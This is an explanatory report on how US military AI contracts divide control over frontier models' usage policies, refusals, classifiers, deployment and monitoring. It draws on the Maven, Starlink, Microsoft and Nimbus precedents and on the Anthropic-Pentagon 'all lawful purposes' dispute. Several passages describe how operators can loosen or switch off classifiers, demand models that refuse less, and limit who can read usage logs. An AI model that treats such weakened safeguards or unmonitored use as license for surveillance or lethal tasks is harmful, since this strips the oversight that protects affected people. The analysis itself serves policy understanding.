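# How Frontier AI Companies' Military Contracts Divide Control over Safety Systems

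## Military AI contracts and the controls they divide

Military AI contracts are agreements under which a defence department buys the use of AI systems from private developers. Since 2025, the United States has signed several for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sell these models to the public and to businesses, and also adapt them for government. The buyer is the Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025 under an executive order. Changing the name officially would take an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). "The Pentagon" and "the Department" also refer to this body.

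Besides setting a price and a list of tasks, these contracts determine who decides what the model may do, who operates its safeguards, which machines it runs on and who may change it. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law whose views appear in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls this "regulation by contract", meaning that the rules for military AI increasingly come from deals between the Pentagon and its suppliers rather than from laws or regulations. She doubts that this method suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Little of the contract text is public. The companies have published some clauses, and a records lawsuit has forced the release of others with heavy redactions. Much of the rest is known only from press reports and the parties' own claims.

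A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because it was trained to. In a test described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to rank targets for drone strikes. A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags those of a prohibited kind. The safety stack consists of refusals, classifiers and the monitoring of use, meaning the logs and the people who look at them. Refusals come from training, so changing them thoroughly means altering the model. A classifier runs beside the model, so whoever operates the servers can loosen it or switch it off without altering the model.

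### How a model reaches a classified network

Supplying an AI model to the military usually involves four parties. The developer trains the model. A cloud host supplies data centres that the government has authorised for sensitive data. An integrator builds an application around the model and connects it to military databases. The military user works with that application and may never deal with the developer.

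According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Department, the company's model Claude took this route first. Anthropic began seeking FedRAMP authorisation, the government's security approval for cloud services, in 2023 and formed partnerships with cloud providers. From 2024, its partnerships with national-security contractors brought Claude into classified systems. The complaint cites a November 2024 announcement that names two of the partners, Amazon's cloud service AWS as host and the data-analytics firm Palantir as integrator. Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for targeting, and Claude supplied Maven's language-model support during the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, as Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Anthropic signed its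 first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office only in 2025, so its presence on classified networks did not depend on that agreement.

The integrator's position between the developer and the military matters because its application can outlast the model inside it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago", along with about 90% of the Department's classified work overall. Maven's users continued working with xAI's Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael was a party to a lawsuit when he spoke and had reason to describe the move as painless. Even so, a developer has less bargaining power when its model can be replaced within a working application than when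 soldiers use its product directly.

The Pentagon also grades cloud environments by "Impact Level", which determines what data they may hold. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data classified up to secret. GenAI.mil, the chat portal that the Department opened in December 2025 for more than three million troops, civilians and contractors, offers models cleared for Level 5. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, Vincent reports. Suppliers and deployment methods vary between workspaces, so an outsider can infer little about a company's terms for a secret network from its terms for GenAI.mil.

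### The contract form and the licence

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook of standard contract clauses, but other transaction agreements do not. Section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code allows the Pentagon to use these agreements for prototypes. Washington Headquarters Services, a Pentagon contracting office, states in a solicitation for an orbital robotics project that such an agreement falls outside the Regulation and all its supplements. One government template, *Agreement No. HR0011-XX-9-XXXX*, instead contains a statement that the purpose is research and development towards a prototype, a task description, and attachments on definitions, reports, property and certifications.

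These agreements have few standard clauses, so the parties negotiate most of the important terms, and a written safeguard exists only if one party asked for it and the other agreed. The agreements suit fast work with companies that do not normally sell to the military. They also leave less information on the public record because, as Poulson points out, they are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the main public database of federal spending.

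Government agencies can also buy AI under an ordinary commercial licence, which includes the company's usage policy, its own list of forbidden uses. OpenAI's published enterprise agreement for federal buyers is one example. An agency places an order under a General Services Administration schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated federal purchases. The order brings the agreement into force between OpenAI and the agency, and the agreement "refers to and incorporates the OpenAI Policies". A use that breaks the usage policy is therefore also a breach of contract, although the list of forbidden uses is in a separate document that nobody negotiated line by line.

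The parties can adjust that list for a military customer. According to Anthropic's complaint, its contracts with the government include an addendum to its usage policy that permits the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the policy for civilian users would not allow. When the military gets a model through an integrator, the developer's terms bind the military user only if the integrator's contract includes them. If the licence lets the company revise its policy without the buyer's agreement, the rules can change after signature, so a buyer who wants fixed rules has to write a particular version into the contract.

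### The four agreements of 2025

In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made prototype awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. CDAO (2025) announced the four together on July 14, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows", systems that use software tools to carry out a chain of steps. Albon (2025) observed in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the office did not name the missions. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the office had vetted the four models for safe use before the awards, it did not explain.

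The $200 million cited in nearly every account of these deals is a ceiling, the most that the government may spend under an agreement. An obligation is money that it has legally committed. The Department's notice for OpenAI, reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, gives a value of $200,000,000 and an obligation at award of $1,999,998, or one per cent of the ceiling. The same record, last modified on March 31, 2026, still shows about $2.0 million obligated and a potential value of $1,999,999, which is hard to reconcile with the $200 million ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists Anthropic's award at up to $1,999,998. Poulson found that another OpenAI contract, to train staff at US Cyber Command, paid $3.5 million. As first funded, the prototype awards were small for companies of this size, but the public records don't show whether the Department paid for later work through other contracts.

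More than 400 pages of contract papers, released under a records request and described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, show more clearly what the companies agreed to do. All four were to build prototypes to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and the papers assign them several of the same tasks.

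The Department and the companies share information with each other. The Department may give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the Department's AI strategy. Google also agreed to give briefings on how adversaries use AI and seminars on responsible deployment. Engineers and policy staff from each company join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where they work through an imagined crisis in a meeting room. The companies also forecast what dangers the next models may bring.

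The last task drew the sharpest criticism. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them. The rationale in the contracts is that the laboratories see the next models before anyone else does, and the Department wants to avoid strategic surprise. The Department may well need the companies' forecasts, but then it also needs a second opinion, and the released papers, which have many redactions, do not establish whether it has one.

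Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, whose descriptions the government redacted, and in early 2026 the Department sought to extend the work to classified networks. OpenAI agreed to this in an amendment dated February 27, 2026, and maintains in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use. Google and xAI followed. PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* lists seven participating firms, including the cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic is not on the list because it insisted on banning mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department then designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that an appeals court upheld in September 2026, according to BusinessToday's *Despite Pentagon blacklist,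 Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

### Six controls that a contract can split

Control over a military model consists of at least six powers, which can be divided between the two parties to a contract.

| Control | If the company holds it | If the government holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | It can forbid uses that the law allows | It can use the model for anything that its own lawyers find lawful |
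| Refusals and filters | It decides what the model declines and what the classifiers block | It can require fewer refusals and set the classifiers itself |
| Place of deployment | It keeps the model on servers that it or its cloud partner runs | It runs the model on its own machines, beyond the company's reach |
| Updates | It can issue or withhold new versions and repairs | It can test each change first, freeze a version or alter the model |
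| Company staff | It chooses which employees work beside the users and what they report back | It decides who gets a clearance and what they may see |
| Remedies | It can suspend service, end the contract or sue over a breach | It can demand a repair, end the contract or turn to another supplier |

In practice, the AI company and its military customer often share control over the same safety system. For example, Anthropic used feedback from national-security agencies to train its Claude Gov models, which refuse less than the civilian versions. The cloud host or the integrator may also have some control.

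One power over an AI system may give its holder little control without related powers. Anthropic's complaint states that the company's usage policy gives it no special capability to "control, oversee, or second-guess" the government's operations. Anthropic had a reason to say this, since the Department was calling it a security risk, but the claim is consistent with the structure of the deal. A usage policy is a promise by the customer. The company needs staff or logs on the network to check whether the customer keeps that promise, and a remedy to act on what it finds. Likewise, a clause that permits all lawful uses does not help an officer whose model still refuses a task, unless the Department can also change the refusals or replace the model.

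The remedies are also unequal. Both sides can rely on the contract and the courts, but the government also has statutory powers that do not depend on the contract, such as the supply-chain-risk designation.

### One request through every control

Suppose an analyst at a military command has 300 intercepted messages in a foreign language and wants one page on those that mention weapons being moved.

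The first control applies before she types anything. A civilian usage policy like Anthropic's prohibits the job. An addendum like the one in Anthropic's government contracts allows it as an exception if the interception was lawful. An "all lawful purposes" clause allows it on the same condition, with no exception needed. Government lawyers decide whether the interception was lawful, elsewhere and usually long beforehand, and the messages themselves don't show what the lawyers decided.

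The user logs in to the integrator's application. The software checks that she is allowed to see the messages and fetches them. It then adds standing instructions that the integrator wrote (keep to the facts, cite message numbers) and sends everything to the model. Those instructions affect which requests the model will carry out, and the model's developer may never have read them.

Where a request goes depends on where the model runs. If the model runs in a cloud host's classified data centre, the request stays on the classified network, and the developer's offices receive nothing unless the contract provides a channel. If it runs on a server the command owns, the cloud host doesn't receive the request either.

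Next, a classifier reads the request. Several messages discuss detonators, and a filter tuned for the public might block them all. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether the analyst can continue. The model may then refuse because the text resembles material it was trained to avoid, though a version like Claude Gov is less likely to. A second classifier may check the summary before she sees it. If all goes well, she has her page in under a minute.

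Now suppose that twelve of the messages came from Americans. The request would look almost the same, and a refusal or filter based on its text could not distinguish a lawful by-product of foreign intelligence from one small piece of a programme aimed at people at home. A single summary is not mass surveillance, but ten thousand a day might be, and only someone who can look across the logs would notice the pattern. The company has a chance of finding out if its cleared employees can read those logs. If only the Department can read them, the check is left to the Department's own lawyers and inspectors.

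The summary also left out a message because the model had trouble with a dialect. The company fixes this in the model's next version. If the government controls updates, it tests the new version first while the analyst keeps using the old one. If the company can install updates directly, the analyst gets the fix sooner, but the Department has to trust that nothing else changed.

Finally, the two sides have different remedies. A company that learns its model is producing bulk summaries of Americans' messages can invoke a ban on domestic surveillance, if its contract has one, and suspend service if the contract allows that. Under a bare "all lawful purposes" clause, it would have to show that the programme is illegal, while the government would hold most of the evidence. If the model had instead declined the analyst's request, her command could press for a version that refuses less or ask the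 integrator to use another company's model.

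## Earlier suppliers that limited military customers

Technology companies have used some of these remedies against military customers before, and at least two have reportedly given them up by contract. The cases involve drone-image software, satellite internet and cloud storage rather than frontier models, but they show what a supplier can do when it objects to a military use and how much it has to know before it can act.

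### Google and Project Maven

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort drone video with software. Google's tools labelled buildings and other objects in the footage for Air Force analysts. The company signed the contract in September 2017 and kept quiet about it until press reports the following March. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees then signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Several employees resigned.

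The employees wanted Google to cancel the contract, but the company only declined to renew it. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff on June 1, 2018 that the deal would end in March 2019, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The work continued for those nine months. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google did not promise to stay out of other military AI contracts.

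Any supplier can decline to renew a contract, so Google needed no special clause. Its employees objected to the purpose of the project itself, so Google also didn't need to prove misuse or see what the analysts did with the labels.

The Pentagon had time to find a replacement for Google on Maven. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Google's Kent Walker wrote that another technology company, which he didn't name, would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor. Google was withdrawing its AI from Maven while supplying computing power to the new vendor.

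Maven then grew far beyond the pilot. According to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), the military has used Maven's tools to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The Department plans to raise spending on the Maven Smart System to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in October 2018, partly because it was unsure the work would fit its new AI Principles and partly because it wanted the Pentagon to split the award among several bidders, Fortune (2018) reported. By 2022 it had returned as one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

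### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX had more immediate power than Google because it operates the Starlink satellites and can turn coverage on or off by area. Ukraine asked Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, for the service two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022. The Ukrainian army soon depended on Starlink to fly drones and aim artillery.

Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had an engineer cut coverage in areas including Kherson that September, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals (Insurance Journal, 2025). Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav, a town that Ukraine later retook. The three people believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear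 retaliation, a fear that some senior American officials shared.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error. A few months earlier, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." Only anonymous sources described the order. Two named Ukrainian witnesses confirmed an outage, though one remembered it lasting several hours and the other several days.

Ukrainian officials had also given a more innocent explanation at the time. They said their troops had advanced so quickly that they entered areas where SpaceX had blocked the service to stop Russians from using it (Bajak, 2023, *President Zelenskyy calls out SpaceX chief who says the country has ‘weaponized’*). Reuters' sources contradict this, saying coverage had previously reached Ukraine's pre-invasion border with Russia.

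Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk told a better-known story, that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage in Crimea disabled before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. The correction matters because an army can plan around a service it has never had, but it may have no fallback if a working service disappears during an attack.

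SpaceX has openly acknowledged imposing other limits. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized" and that Ukraine had used it in ways that were "not part of any agreement". She said the company could take steps to limit military uses and had done so, but gave no details. The next day, Ukraine's digital minister reported no problems with the service, and some Ukrainian attack drones have since carried Starlink antennas.

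It is unclear how much SpaceX could see of Ukraine's use of Starlink. A former White House staffer told Reuters that before the shutdown, Musk had asked American officials whether they knew where and how Ukraine was using Starlink on the battlefield. If this account is right, the company may have known where it was providing coverage without knowing what the soldiers were doing with it. In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed an agreement to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. Its terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement limits SpaceX's power to cut the service again.

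### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft can cut off customers' access to its services, and its standard terms of service forbid them to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025, the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military spy agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

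Microsoft opened a review, and in September it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, explained the decision in a published message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. He said they found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

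Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This is a company's account of its own conduct, but it is fairly convincing because the admission is unflattering. According to the campaign group AFSC, the surveillance had gone on for three years, and the decision reversed a position Microsoft had taken only months earlier (AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*). Microsoft had a rule against the practice but acted only after others brought it evidence.

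The cut-off was narrow. Smith said it did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. It may not have ended the surveillance, since intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

### The terms of Project Nimbus

Amazon would have much less freedom to do what Microsoft did. In 2021, Amazon and Google won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including the military. The contract is confidential, but the Guardian obtained leaked finance ministry documents that include a finalised version. According to +972 Magazine's report on the documents, republished by The Wire, the contract bars the companies from restricting how Israel uses the services, even if the use breaks their own terms. A company that cut Israel off would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties.

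A finance ministry analysis lists only three limits on Israel's use of the services: it may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Israeli officials wanted these protections because they worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push the companies to leave. The companies reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept these protections.

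A few months before Google won the Project Nimbus contract, it expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use its software, according to an internal report obtained for The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). A consultancy Google had hired advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. According to a second internal report, written after the award, Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

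The internal reports describe a team of Google employees, Israeli nationals with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the company. A supplier's management therefore may not learn what a military customer is doing, even when some of its staff work closely with that customer.

The contract also weakens foreign courts as an outside check. If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to reveal it, they must reportedly tip off Israel by sending it a payment based on that country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Both companies deny evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry says it is baseless to suggest that it compels companies to break the law.

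Google says its acceptable use policy governs Nimbus and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence work. Amazon says it has no "visibility" into its customers' workloads. Neither statement really addresses the leaked terms. A usage policy can apply even if another clause stops the company from acting on a breach.

### The AI companies loosen their own rules

After withdrawing from Maven, Google published AI Principles in June 2018 that ruled out technologies mainly intended to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and AI for surveillance. OpenAI's terms for customers had a broader ban on any "military and warfare" use.

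OpenAI removed its ban in January 2024, and Google dropped its weapons and surveillance pledge in February 2025. OpenAI received its prototype award from the Pentagon about 17 months after removing the ban, and Google received its own five months after dropping the pledge. The Intercept presents the reversals as a sign of how far the industry has moved from its earlier commitments, though the timing doesn't prove that either company changed its rules to win the work.

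Neither company needed anyone's permission, because a company can delete a principle it has published, and nobody outside has a contract to enforce. In 2025 the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked shareholders to reject an independent audit of whether customers' surveillance and military uses of its products contribute to human rights harms. The board cited Google's AI Principles as one of its reasons, although Google had already removed the relevant bans from them.

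A restriction in a signed contract is harder to remove because the customer has to agree to the change. It is also harder to obtain. The Pentagon, for example, excluded Anthropic for insisting on two such restrictions.

### Notice, knowledge and the danger to troops

For the military customers, these cases differed mainly in how much warning they got. Google gave the Pentagon nine months' notice. Ukrainian soldiers got no warning and, during the outage, no explanation, according to Reuters' sources. Microsoft told the defence ministry what it was disabling and kept other services running.

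For the supplier, the more important difference is how much it must know before it can act. Google could decline to renew its Maven contract because it disliked the project, and Musk could act on his fear of what Russia might do. Microsoft needed evidence of a breach, which it got only after a leak. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google and Amazon would have no contractual right to stop service even if they had good evidence.

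Military customers have a serious objection to any supplier that can withdraw its service. Commanders plan attacks around the tools they have, and soldiers can die if a tool disappears mid-operation. The executive who withdraws it isn't in the chain of command, may not know what the commanders know and won't have to answer for the losses. The Kherson outage is the clearest example, if Reuters' sources are right. Israeli officials had the same worry when they drafted Nimbus, and one document describes the risk that suppliers "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it.

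The United States is also exposed to this risk. During his quarrel with President Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission a SpaceX spacecraft that the government relies on. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had to consider whether it counted as notice of termination. Lori Garver, a former NASA deputy head, told Reuters that the government needed "contractual assurances" that Musk would not cut off its services. With AI models, the Department has gone further and insists on being "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase that Toh and Ayoub quote.

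The danger to troops is a strong argument against sudden shutdowns. It is a much weaker argument against letting a contract expire or naming a forbidden use before the contract begins, because commanders can plan around both. As a compromise, a contract could ban suspension during an operation but let the supplier leave after a notice period. The service would keep running during that period, so a misuse could harm people before the supplier left.

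A company that promises in a contract not to cut off a service still has the technical ability to do so while it operates that service, and the customer can usually only seek compensation afterwards. Poland, which has bought roughly half of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, uses several satellite systems for its own needs. "In wartime, you want redundancy," its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told Reuters. The Pentagon has some of the same protection in Maven, which kept working after it lost Claude.

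## Company usage policies and the "all lawful purposes" clause

Since 2025, the Pentagon and its AI suppliers have argued mainly about who decides, before work begins, which uses a contract forbids. One approach starts from the company's usage policy, which the company wrote and expects to interpret. The other allows "all lawful purposes", which limits the government only by the laws that already bind it, as its own lawyers interpret them.

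The two methods can lead to different decisions about the same job. Suppose a military office buys phone-location records from a data broker and wants a model to identify which phones in an American city were at a series of protests. Under a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, the office must consider whether the ban covers the job, and the company can dispute its answer. Under the lawful-purposes clause, the office's lawyers look for a statute or constitutional rule that forbids the analysis. If they find none, the work goes ahead, and the company has no contractual ground to object, even if it had this kind of job in mind when it wrote its policy.

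"Lawful" also covers some rules that are much easier to change than others. Only Congress can repeal a statute, but the Department can rewrite its own directives, including DoD Directive 3000.09, the autonomous weapons policy that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless a contract fixes the rules as of the day of signing, the Department can later permit itself something it forbade at that time, without the company's agreement.

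A contract can also combine the two methods by allowing all lawful uses except a few named ones. Anthropic says it offered the Pentagon such a contract.

### How Anthropic's terms changed

Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's wording comes from the complaint it filed on March 9, 2026, after the talks failed. Anthropic claimed in the complaint that its usage policy had "always" prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its addendum for government customers, which relaxed some of the policy's other bans, reportedly applied from March 2025, a few months before the Pentagon's prototype award.

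In September 2025 the Department reportedly asked for "all lawful uses" instead. According to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*, the talks broke down over GenAI.mil, the Department's chat portal, where officials wanted to offer Claude without the two bans. A chat portal for unclassified work is unlikely to be used to run an autonomous weapon, so the Department was probably more concerned with its standing terms than with any particular use of the portal.

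In the fourth paragraph of its complaint, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Anthropic Sues Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Anthropic alleges that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his officials demanded that it discard its usage restrictions "altogether". The company says it "largely agreed" and insisted on keeping only the two bans. If this is accurate, Anthropic was ready to give up most of its restrictions for this customer, a larger concession than the public dispute suggests.

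Outside accounts support the outline. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to remove the restrictions from Anthropic's existing contract and sign a new one for "all lawful use". The restrictions were therefore already in force while the military was using Claude. Anthropic goes further and claims, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that the Department "had previously agreed to those same conditions". Signing a contract with a usage policy attached counts as agreement, but it doesn't show that any senior official had thought about the two bans beforehand.

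Press accounts word the bans differently, and the differences would matter in a contract. Tom's Hardware describes the first as a ban on fully autonomous weapons "without human oversight" and the second as a ban on mass domestic surveillance of US citizens. A drone that picks its own target while an officer watches and can call it off might be allowed under that wording of the first ban, yet still count as "lethal autonomous warfare", the phrase in the complaint. A US permanent resident isn't a citizen but might well be one of the "Americans" whom Anthropic meant to protect. Officials had reason to worry about leaving such questions to a supplier.

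### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

While the talks went on, the Pentagon made the demand its policy for every supplier. The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum from Hegseth to the Pentagon's senior leaders on January 9. Unlike most of the contracts, the memorandum is public. Most of it deals with speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

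On the fifth page of his memorandum, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" to require models free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and free of usage-policy constraints that "may limit lawful military applications". To prevent such constraints, he directed the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also told the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

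Read strictly, the word "may" required officials to reject even a ban on something the Department had no plans to do, so Anthropic's two exceptions failed however narrowly the company drew them. Three days later, Hegseth promised in a speech that AI at the Department would operate within the law. He added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted in Inside Government Contracts, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). When that article appeared in February, the Department had not yet released its standard clause.

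*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the memorandum, argues that an any-lawful-use clause shifts responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. That could be sensible, since the Department knows far more than a supplier about how its people will use a model. But Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend.) The Department was thus taking over the suppliers' part in managing risk while telling its own staff to be less cautious.

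### Elected officials or a chief executive

Jeremy Lewin and Emil Michael, two officials who have made the government's case, argue that elected institutions should decide how the military uses AI, not a company's chief executive. Voters choose the president and the Congress that writes the laws and provides the money, but they didn't elect Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and can't remove him if he judges a question of war badly.

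On this view, "lawful" is a serious limit. The Constitution restricts searches, statutes restrict surveillance, and the law of war restricts whom soldiers may attack. If those rules are too weak, citizens can press Congress to strengthen them for every supplier. A usage policy binds only one company's customers, and the company can rewrite it.

There is also a practical argument against supplier-specific limits. Terms such as "mass surveillance" need interpretation, and if the supplier's interpretation counts, an officer with an urgent task has to consult the supplier or guess. The Department buys models from several developers and swaps them within the same application, as it did in the Maven targeting system. If each model had its own list of prohibited uses, a task allowed with one model could breach a contract after the integrator switched to another.

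Anthropic's case begins with gaps in the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) describes two of them in a letter to Hegseth, writing that the Department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing personal data on Americans, and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. (She calls the first practice "incidental collection", but that term usually means picking up Americans' messages while spying on foreigners, not buying data.) Language models make the first gap more important because they remove much of the cost of having analysts read the data. That cost limited how useful the data was, which protected people whom no statute protected.

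Anthropic's other argument to the court is that, in its judgement, Claude "cannot safely or reliably" do either job. Part of the reason is that Claude can now act as an agent with little human input. PPC Land's *Anthropic sues US government over Claude ban and supply chain label* reports that the complaint describes such uses as riskier than a chatbot's answers.

This judgement rests on less evidence than some coverage implies. Anthropic stated in its complaint that it "has never tested Claude for those uses". PPC Land's article on the ruling refers to Anthropic's "own testing", which supposedly found that the company couldn't guarantee Americans' civil rights if the military used Claude in these ways, but the complaint is the better authority on what Anthropic told the court. Without tests, the company can't show how often Claude would pick the wrong target. The Department can't point to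 a good record either, and it is reasonable to ask for evidence from whoever wants to go ahead with a lethal use.

The two bans rest on different grounds, and the government's argument is weaker against the ban on weapons, where Anthropic is mostly making a claim about its product. A manufacturer that says its engine isn't fit to fly through ice is not taking command of the air force, and pilots would be foolish to ignore the warning. Because a claim like this can stop being true as the product improves, the parties could have agreed to let the ban lapse once a model passed a test, with both the Department and the company monitoring the results.

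The surveillance ban can't lapse in that way, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective. The objection to private lawmaking has real force here, because Anthropic wanted a rule that Congress had not passed. But it depends on elected institutions deciding instead, and where Congress has never addressed a practice, the executive branch and its lawyers decide, usually in secret. The appeal to elected institutions would be more convincing if Congress could read the contracts' terms, but Senator Warren complained to Hegseth that the Department had continued to refuse to answer Congress's questions about them.

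A company's refusal to do certain work also does little to constrain the military if another supplier will do it. By Anthropic's account, Claude was for a time the only frontier model on the Department's classified systems, and in that period Anthropic's private rules did constrain the military in practice. With several suppliers on those systems, the Department could accept one company's exceptions and use another company's model for the excluded work. Federal judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's request for an emergency order in March 2026, left the argument open, saying her ruling was not about that policy debate, according to Fortune (2026).

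### Google, xAI and the agreements of May 1, 2026

Other companies accepted broader terms, though little of the text is public. xAI reached a deal in February 2026 to put its Grok model on classified systems, and OpenAI followed within days and published parts of its clauses. On May 1 the Department announced more agreements for classified networks, covering secret data and the level above. The first reports listed seven companies, but Warren's letter of July 6 names eight: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection.

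The Department's announcement, as Warren quotes it, describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use", which may mean the same as "any lawful use" or may be narrower because of the word "operational". The wording also covers companies that supply very different things. Amazon and Oracle mainly provide data centres, while Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote. A promise to allow all lawful operational use limits a cloud host's ability to cut off storage and computing, while for a model developer it affects what the model will help with.

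Press reports say that Google's agreement disclaims any right to veto lawful government operations and requires the company to help adjust its filters. The reported veto language remains unconfirmed because, according to Warren, the Department had still not given Congress or the public any meaningful contractual details in July. If the contract does include that language, it would add only a little to a lawful-use clause, which already leaves Google no ground to object. It would mainly stop Google from arguing that a safety statement elsewhere in the contract lets it halt an operation.

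Warren asked Hegseth much of what outsiders would need to know: whether all eight companies had signed identical language, how it differed from xAI's February terms, whether OpenAI's February 28 wording was still in force, and whether the Department had offered any company narrower terms that it had refused to Anthropic. If no company got an exception, the Department was applying its principle consistently. If one did, the Department objected to Anthropic, or to the particular exceptions Anthropic wanted, more than to exceptions in general.

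Warren, a critic of the administration and of the war in Iran, suspects the Department of using the other deals as leverage. She cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. The deals would have that effect regardless of intent, because each new supplier that accepts "all lawful purposes" makes it easier for the Department to do without one that won't.

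### The civilian agencies' clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the federal government, tried to write a similar rule into its own contracts. The clause would apply to agencies that buy the same models through GSA, but not to the Pentagon's prototype agreements. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract.

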